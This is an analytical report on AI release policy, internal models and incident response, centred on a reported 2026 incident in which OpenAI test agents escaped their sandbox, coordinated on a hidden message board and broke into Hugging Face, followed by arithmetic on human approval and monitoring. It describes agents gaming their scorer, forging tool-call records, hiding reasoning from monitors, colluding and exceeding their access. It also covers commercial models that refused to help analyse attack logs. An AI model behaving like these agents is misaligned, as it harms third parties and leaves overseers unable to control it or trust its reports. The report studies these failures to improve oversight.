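The cancellation is good evidence that tests can stop a release at a leading company. But OpenAI lost only an upgrade, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had launched two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. The same decision would be harder for a company with nothing else to sell and a competitor ahead.

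### Models that stay inside the company

A company that cancels a model's release can still use the model internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before a public release makes sense for products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. An AI model can do harm before release, because employees may misuse it, someone may steal it, or it may act in ways nobody intended.

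In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them internally. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the attack and similar cases at Anthropic. A more gradual release to customers would not have prevented any of these incidents.

Internal models also speed up research on their successors. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release. It was also less confident in its risk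 assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in ability. Customers can't help the company learn what those tests miss if they never use the model.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from METR's assessment to measure how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. From late February to late September 2026, the average lead was about 5 points on Anthropic's AECI index, or 5.4 points after allowing for the time when Fable 5 was unavailable.

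A lead of 5 points equals nearly four months of progress at the growth rate before Claude Opus 4.5 (15.5 points a year) and about two months at the later rate (28.8 points a year). The conversion is rough because Anthropic may have recalibrated the index. Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April, but its successor, Mythos 5, scored only 159.46 in the September system card. The chart also dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so any team that had a model earlier would have been further ahead of the public than the average suggests.

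The lead could grow even if companies release models as promptly as they do now. At 28.8 points a year, a two-month lag amounts to about 5 points, and at twice that pace, nearly 10. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expects the lag to grow. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) argues that a public release requires a lot of work that doesn't help internal research, such as building safeguards against misuse, arranging secure access through cloud companies and training the model to make slides. Companies may also fear a political reaction if each release threatens more jobs. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first would have little reason to do this work and risk that reaction for some extra sales. But companies still have to pay for chips, which gives them a strong reason to keep selling good models.

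Safety problems could also widen the lead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Reinforcement learning had made models better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. The most advanced models had also hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

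Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of two large workforces. Some sources think researchers can fix the problems, while others want to stop training new models. But both companies took the concern seriously in their replies. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work.

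### Checks before internal use

Companies check models before letting employees use them, but the checks can be short. Anthropic's check of Mythos Preview took 24 hours, less than the three days that even hurried outside evaluators usually get before a public release.

OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, which employees may not use until they have passed it. The company also isolates these models more strictly, encrypts their checkpoints and monitors everything they do, including their chains of thought. A blocking evaluation has an advantage over a fixed review period because a bad result keeps the model out of use for as long as the problem lasts. However, its reliability depends on the quality of the test and the pass mark, and a model that recognizes the test may pass it and still misbehave later.

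Improving the protections around a model can take much longer than checking the model itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs longer, and restarted one only on 28 August. A company that discovers a weakness on the first day of internal use may therefore have to choose between going weeks without the model and using it for weeks with protections it knows are inadequate.

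Companies may also leave existing safeguards switched off for their own staff. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune in October that, many times, "internal safeguards have not been deployed". One ordinary reason is that a misuse filter that blocks customers from asking about cyberattacks would also get in the way of employees who study them. Those employees may need to switch off the filter, but they rarely have a good reason to switch off monitors for the model's own misbehavior. OpenAI says the monitoring it provides for customers' use of GPT-6 Astra resembles what it uses internally.

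### Whether researchers should use only public models

According to Mills, some people think a solution is for companies to keep their most capable models internal. The public would benefit through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. Brinton, by contrast, proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research, so that outsiders could examine any model helping to build the next one. Brinton thinks companies could accept this because it would not reduce their revenue much, but concedes that it would not slow development enough by itself.

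Patel would let a model help build its successor only after the public had used it for at least 90 days. Patel mainly argues that a company that can't trust a model with customers should trust it even less to build the next model, since the model could corrupt the training data or leave hidden ways for its successors to escape. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarizes the principle as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

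Patel claims that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor, but this is true only of some dangers. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people and exceeded its instructions, and both faults are at least as dangerous in a research lab as in a customer's office. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because attackers could misuse it, and a company can reduce misuse by its own staff through vetting and access controls, which it can't do for the whole public. A perfectly obedient model could therefore be too dangerous for ten million strangers but fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers.

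Patel partly answers this by allowing the public and internal versions to differ. Anthropic could use Mythos for research if Fable was available to the public, and Fable could refuse to help with advanced AI research. But the public would then be testing a model with extra safeguards and using it for different work. Ninety days of public use of Fable without an incident would be only indirect evidence of how Mythos behaves when it has access to training code.

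The proposal could also lead companies to release models sooner. Today, a company that delays a release by a week for more review loses a week of sales, but its researchers can usually keep using the model. Under Brinton's rule, they would have to wait too. If the model makes them 20% faster, they lose 1.4 days' worth of research for each week of review. If it doubles their speed, they lose a full week's worth. The pressure to shorten review would therefore be greatest for the models that speed up research most, although those models probably need the longest review.

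Patel's 90 days would not remove this pressure. The countdown starts at release, so a company that cuts a week from its review can still begin research use a week earlier. The waiting period gives people time to discover faults and withdraw the model before it helps to build another, but it does not prevent users from causing serious harm with the model in the meantime. Patel says companies should take the time they need to build safeguards, but a company in a race has a reason to decide that it needs very little time.

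A minimum review before release, such as the 20 business days in the EU Code's guidance, would reduce the incentive to rush. A simpler option is to require a model to pass the same tests for deception and unauthorized actions before internal research use as before public release, without requiring the company to release it. This would address the faults that matter most inside a company without pushing a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands onto the market. The public would learn less than if release were required, since outsiders would still depend on the company or its evaluators for information about what the internal model could do. On balance, it seems the safer rule, provided someone outside the company can see the test results.

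### Rivals, stolen weights and open models

A staged release controls only the developer's own model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Logan Graham expected other developers to have comparable systems in six to 18 months. Four months later, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. In testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack.

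Defenders kept their head start that day because OpenAI, too, restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The head start lasts only until attackers can use a comparable model, so its length depends on the least careful developer who can build one. For the restriction to keep working, each additional company at the frontier has to restrict its model too, and competition gives each of them a reason not to.

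A leak can end a staged release much sooner. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked after 12 days. Hosted access is safer than giving early users copies, because they can use the model without having its weights. But thieves can also steal weights from the developer, including those of a model it never meant to release. Encrypting checkpoints, as OpenAI does, makes this harder.

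Deliberately publishing the weights is equally permanent. When OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for further safety tests in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Samaa TV. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) also calls such a release irreversible. The company, which publishes open-weight models itself, still recommends releasing in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage while helping defenders prepare for the next.

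A developer could follow this advice by hosting a model for three months, fixing the problems users find, and only then publishing the weights. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw the next day, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old one.

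## How long it takes to detect and stop an incident

If a model does harm despite testing and restricted access, the damage depends on how quickly people notice and stop it. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because both companies published timelines.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software from a package server inside OpenAI. No model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They used the package server to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in those messages were among the 198.

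### A timeline from both accounts

The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier reprints the summary of *Anatomy* in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). All times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package server, the first known case |
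| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents there |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an OpenAI team sees both the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the run need not stop |
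| 4 July | The agents' activity knocks out the server |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the server and blocks the flaw behind the administrator access |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production system first gives the agents confidential data |
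| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, as Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same incident |
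| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face starts its count on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on a hijacked machine outside both companies. OpenAI dates the break-in itself to 11–13 July. OpenAI's report shows that the repair after the outage came over the two days following 4 July. By 8 July the agents had found a way around the repair. An earlier timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, lists both the outage and the repair under 4 July (Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

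Sources suggest different dates for when Hugging Face noticed the attack. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) put the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests Saturday the 11th.

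Both could be right if automated systems raised alerts on Saturday and staff recognized them as an attack only on Monday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a consultancy's summary, supports this reading. Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while the attack was running. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which also suggests a problem with weekend alerts.

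### Which part of the response took longest

Two companies had to respond, so the table gives two response times. Both start at 04:38 on 11 July, when confidential data first leaked from Hugging Face's systems.

| Part of the response | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Less than 2 days 10 hours | 8 days 7 hours |
| Attribution | Not needed to cut off access | Alert traced to ExploitGym within hours, and to the Hugging Face attack the next day |
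| Decision and containment | Access cut off by 14:14 on 13 July | First runs stopped 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |

Hugging Face ended the break-in about 58 hours after the first leak. It locked the agents out without knowing whose they were.

At OpenAI, detection took up 97% of the time between the first leak and when staff began stopping runs. The alert on 19 July came from a second attack, on OpenAI's own systems, rather than from the one on Hugging Face. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the first.

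OpenAI discovered its role in the attack partly by luck. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Three days before OpenAI reported the credentials, it had asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected its data. By the time OpenAI noticed its role, someone had already alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report summarized by the security writer Pierluigi Paganini (Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*).

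Measuring from 11 July leaves out OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack, which came two weeks earlier. Agents gained administrator access to the package server on the evening of 26 June, and an alert followed on the 27th, at most 28 hours later. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. They still advised that the run could continue, and it went on for another week, until the server failed.

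Most of OpenAI's delay after the break-in therefore came before it detected the attack. A faster alarm on 11 July would have shortened the attack, but a decision on 27 June to stop the tests until someone had read the messages might have prevented it.

### How fast the agents moved

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took in four and a half days, an average of 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, but agents that try hundreds of actions an hour can succeed even if very few of them work.

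The agents also learned from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined the incident at OpenAI, found that more than 50 agents had joined a new message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. One agent suggested a general way to produce the answers to all their tasks within an hour, and the group worked out the method within hours.

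On 11 July, the agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face at 04:35 and received confidential data three minutes later. By 05:04 they had posted working credentials for Hugging Face's systems on their message board. They first ran their own commands at 16:07. According to OpenAI, they gained administrative access and control of the underlying machines across several clusters (groups of servers) less than 13 hours later. The most important step came less than seven hours after the first command. noze reports that one stolen credential gave them administrator rights in several clusters at 22:43.

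OpenAI's experience on 19 July shows how much can happen during a fairly quick response. Its staff needed five and a half hours to get from the alert to stopping the first runs. In that time:

- after 2 hours 40 minutes, agents had begun reading 956 secrets (passwords, keys and similar data) from a company store;
- after just under 4 hours, they had full control of one of the underlying machines;
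- after 4 hours 45 minutes, one of them had created a new administrator account on the package server, which staff deleted about eight hours later;
- after 5 hours 31 minutes, they solved the test task they had been given, three minutes before staff began to shut the runs down.

Five and a half hours was long enough for the agents to go from making suspicious requests to controlling a cluster. The same delay might be reasonable against a human intruder, who has to sleep and can try only a few things at once.

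### Why the warnings did not lead to action

The first problem was that the warnings looked familiar. Models often cheat on tests, and OpenAI describes fighting this as a constant effort, so an agent that leaves a note asking for a missing file could look like one more example. The behavior was also partly a security breach and partly a fault in the model, so it didn't fit neatly into an existing category. OpenAI says recognizing such cases can take expertise from several specialist teams.

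A team had seen the messages and the internet access in May, and on-call staff found the message board again on 27 June. But when OpenAI repaired the server in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or did not understand why it mattered. They treated the incident as a software flaw. The repair removed that flaw and some of the agents' access, but the tests resumed with the same kinds of agents and the same unsolved tasks. The agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server went online.

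The slow response in May may also have made the later agents more dangerous. According to Willison, on 11 June OpenAI began training the persistent research model behind most of the attack, while messages from earlier agents were still on the server. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply. When a company trains models continuously, the next model can learn from an incident that nobody stops.

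OpenAI also had little monitoring of research tests, where it turned out to be needed. Its automated monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, had concentrated on agents writing code for employees. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI improved its searches for such behavior after learning what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had acted differently from those on call on 27 June.

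### The models that refused to help

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face ran AI models over more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then installed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

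The depth of this analysis mattered for containment, because a company can't be sure it has replaced every stolen credential until it knows which ones the intruders hold. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. The rest were in encoded traffic that Hugging Face had to decode first.

The researchers who later investigated at OpenAI ran into the same kind of safeguards when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, and OpenAI switched the safeguards off for them. A victim cannot count on such help during an attack. Developers could reduce the problem by approving trusted responders in advance. Hugging Face advises organizations to choose and check, before any incident, a model that can run in-house. The refusals cannot explain why OpenAI took much longer than Hugging Face to respond, because OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to analyze.

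### What stopped the agents

Wijk and colleagues could not find out why many agents' runs ended at about the same time around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply afterwards, a day before Hugging Face cut off access. If those runs had continued, Hugging Face's staff would have faced a much larger attack on Monday morning.

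Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. But OpenAI had not stopped the underlying behavior, and on 19 July other agents used keys left behind by the earlier attack to regain administrator access. This time OpenAI stopped the tests. By the next day it had blocked ExploitGym completely and cut the research environment off from the package server.

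OpenAI stopped the test within hours but needed more than a week to find every copy of the model involved. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, and two days later it stopped training the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version that was still in use.

### What OpenAI changed

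OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to reinforcement learning and to tests of frontier models. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

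If both targets are met, people would decide what to do within an hour of a warning. That would have been too slow to protect the first credentials on 11 July, which were on the message board 26 minutes after the leak, but it would have been about 17 hours before the agents gained administrator rights in several clusters. OpenAI's separate mechanism for halting a research model within 35 seconds would have made little difference in July, because almost all of the delay came from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

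The most valuable change is that doubt now leads to a pause, but this may not cover every case. The staff who investigated the 27 June alert knew that the activity was real but judged that it was not serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI is therefore also writing rules on which behaviors staff must report upward and who may stop a run. On a page of the security-training organization SANS (*SEC536*), someone who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident similarly recommends giving each agent a named human owner and, before any incident begins, giving someone the authority to shut it down.

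### The outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and the contents of the main message board. Their report came out on 26 August, 44 days after the break-in ended.

They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

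Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

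In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. The cases the investigators found were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But responders use these records to decide what happened, so more extensive forgery could lead them to stop the wrong agent or declare an incident over too early.

The investigators acknowledged several limits to their work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), too much for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes described bad behavior too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied. The team also had no access to the research model, and some of the agents' activity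 was missing from the data.

The terms of the investigation are also open to criticism. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The agreed questions covered the agents' behavior but not the earlier warnings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards or how it handled the incident. The independent report therefore cannot explain why OpenAI took so long to respond, and the public has only OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June.

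Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing. But OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out, and they say the report notes any removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The findings on what the agents did therefore deserve a good deal of trust, but a study of the company's response would need an investigator who can choose the questions.

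### How far the case generalizes

Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe limited damage. According to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI's list is longer because it includes Hugging Face's own property, such as four private code repositories and many credentials. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that the agents had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation.

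The damage was small because the agents never tried to cause irreversible harm, not because the response was good. They held administrator rights at Hugging Face for more than 39 hours before the company locked them out, which would have been enough time for an attacker to delete data or demand a ransom. Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Sysdig had documented one such attack in the same month, which it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack. Hugging Face met the response-time condition because these agents attempted no such harm, and the same response could fail against agents that did.

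The chance of an attack like this is probably much lower in ordinary products. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, and they offer little reassurance about research, where developers will go on testing more capable models with their safeguards off.

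The security expert Jake Williams told TechCrunch, according to Tom's Hardware, that the episode was a failure of control because a properly contained model could not have done these things. If he is right, a more careful company might have avoided the attack, and OpenAI's delay is weak evidence of how long other companies would take.

Anthropic's record suggests that slow detection is not unique to OpenAI. Anthropic took seven months to find the unauthorized access that one of its models had gained in January 2026, compared with eight days for OpenAI. During that time, no victim announced an attack that might have prompted a search. The known delays may be shorter than typical ones because the comparison leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

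Some delays should shrink with experience. Staff who have read about the July 2026 incident are less likely to dismiss a message board that agents have built for themselves. But attribution could easily be harder next time. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI were on good terms, and each held half the evidence. Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. In that case, a phone call about leaked credentials would probably not have settled the question of attribution in a day.

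## Human approval and monitoring of fast-acting AI agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took an action every 22 seconds on average, too fast for anyone to approve each one with care. A company that runs agents this fast can involve a person before each action, after the work is done, or once an automatic check has stopped an agent.

| Arrangement | Delay | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
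| Approval before an action | Every action waits for a person | Any harm the person recognizes, even if nobody could undo it |
| Review afterwards | None for the agent | Repeated harm, and damage that is still growing or that people can reverse |
| Automatic stop, then human review | Only the stopped work waits | Any harm the check recognizes in time |

Approval takes the most time. Suppose an agent needs an hour and 200 actions to finish a job, and a person takes 30 seconds to judge each action. The job now takes 160 minutes, and the person spends 100 of them approving actions, so one person can't supervise two such agents without delaying them further.

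Reviewing an agent's work afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, but the review can come very late. OpenAI used its model GPT-5.4 to review the work of its internal coding agents, according to IT Brief UK within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction. If an agent does something harmful at the start of a six-hour run, the alert could come six and a half hours later.

An automatic stop can prevent irreversible harm only if the check runs before the action. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists blocking measures separately from asynchronous monitoring, which examines actions after they have happened. AISI added real-time monitoring after Mythos 5 acted against real people during one of the institute's tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had added this monitoring and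 tightened control of internet access.

### The arithmetic of attention

If a company's agents take 10 million actions a day and a monitor flags 0.1% of them, the company has 10,000 alerts to review each day. At five minutes per alert, this would take about 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Because the agents run every day and each reviewer works five days a week, the company would need about 146 reviewers, before allowing for holidays.

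If harmful actions are rare, most of these alerts will be false alarms. The table compares three settings of the same monitor, assuming that 100 of the 10 million actions are harmful. The detection figures are invented, but changing any monitor's setting so that it flags fewer actions will also make it miss more of the harmful ones.

| Share of actions flagged | Alerts a day | Reviewers needed each day | Harmful actions flagged | Harmful actions missed | False alarms among alerts |
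|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,042 | 98 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 104 | 90 | 10 | 99.1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | About 10 | 70 | 30 | 93.0% |

At the middle setting, a reviewer handles 96 alerts a day and sees a real one less than once a day. People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when a hundredth did.

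If alert reviewers made mistakes at similar rates, the company with 1,042 reviewers would catch at most 69 of the 100 harmful actions. The company with 104 would catch about 63, and the one with 10 at most 59. Reading logs is different from searching images, so the exact numbers mean little. But a hundred times as many reviewers could catch surprisingly few additional harmful actions if nearly everything they read is harmless.

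OpenAI set a very high threshold for alerting people about its coding agents. AINews reported that its monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of agent runs in about five months and sent people roughly 1,000 alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about seven alerts a day, or 35 minutes of work if each takes five minutes to review. No alert reached the highest severity level, which could mean that nothing that severe happened or that the monitor missed something.

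*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched for unauthorized access by its models after finding an incident that its first scan had missed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. A hundred people spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed nearly four years, so Anthropic used Claude to review them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

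Anthropic has also measured what a higher threshold misses. In "auto mode", its coding agent, Claude Code, uses an automatic check instead of a person to approve commands. A fast filter leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage examines whatever the filter blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
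|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If the same rates held for 10 million harmless actions a day, the fast filter alone would block 850,000 of them, and both stages together would block 40,000. Reviewing every block by hand would take about 8,900 people with the fast filter alone and 420 with both stages. However, using both stages misses more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

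Even 40,000 blocks a day would be too many for most companies to review, so auto mode rarely calls a person. The agent receives the refusal and usually finds a safer way to continue. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of taking five minutes of someone's attention. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

### How well people review

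Psychologists call over-trust in a machine's advice automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to point out events, the students using it noticed 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

Training only partly protects reviewers against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

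A permission prompt also acts as advice, because the agent asks only for things it has decided to do. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To measure carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

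The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though hasty testers may also have been more likely than careful ones to reach 50 prompts.

Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers caught six of those. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

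Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on projects they cared about, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Data from real use point in the same direction, though. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would explain part of the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

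Approval may work better for a few large decisions than for many small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single commands. The higher rate suggests that people read plans before answering, though some of the rejections are surely matters of taste. Too many prompts can also lead people to turn approval off. Sixty-two percent of Claude Code's users have at some point skipped permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

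There is less research on people reviewing finished AI-written code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each reviewer read four pieces of code, three of which contained bugs the researchers knew about. The researchers randomly varied whether a label described the author as junior or senior and whether it said the author had used AI. The seniority label biased the ratings, but the AI label did not. A company therefore shouldn't assume that labeling code as AI-written will make reviewers more careful.

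AI assistance for reviewers has had mixed results too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional severe ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to particular places, which is consistent with automation bias. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in this kind of review.

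### Automatic halts in stock markets

Stock markets have long used software that acts faster than people can follow. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, began using new code that a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. Old code on that server sent a flood of unwanted orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the company. At that average rate of about $10 million a minute, a five-minute review of one alert would have cost about $50 million.

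Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The company had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. OpenAI's staff similarly saw warnings in 2026 but did not act on them. While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. An automatic stop at that limit would have prevented almost all of the loss, even if no one understood the fault.

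The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows what such a stop can do. US share prices fell sharply within minutes, and the most heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in that contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, according to the 2010 report by the two federal market regulators. Many individual shares had no such safeguard and kept falling. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

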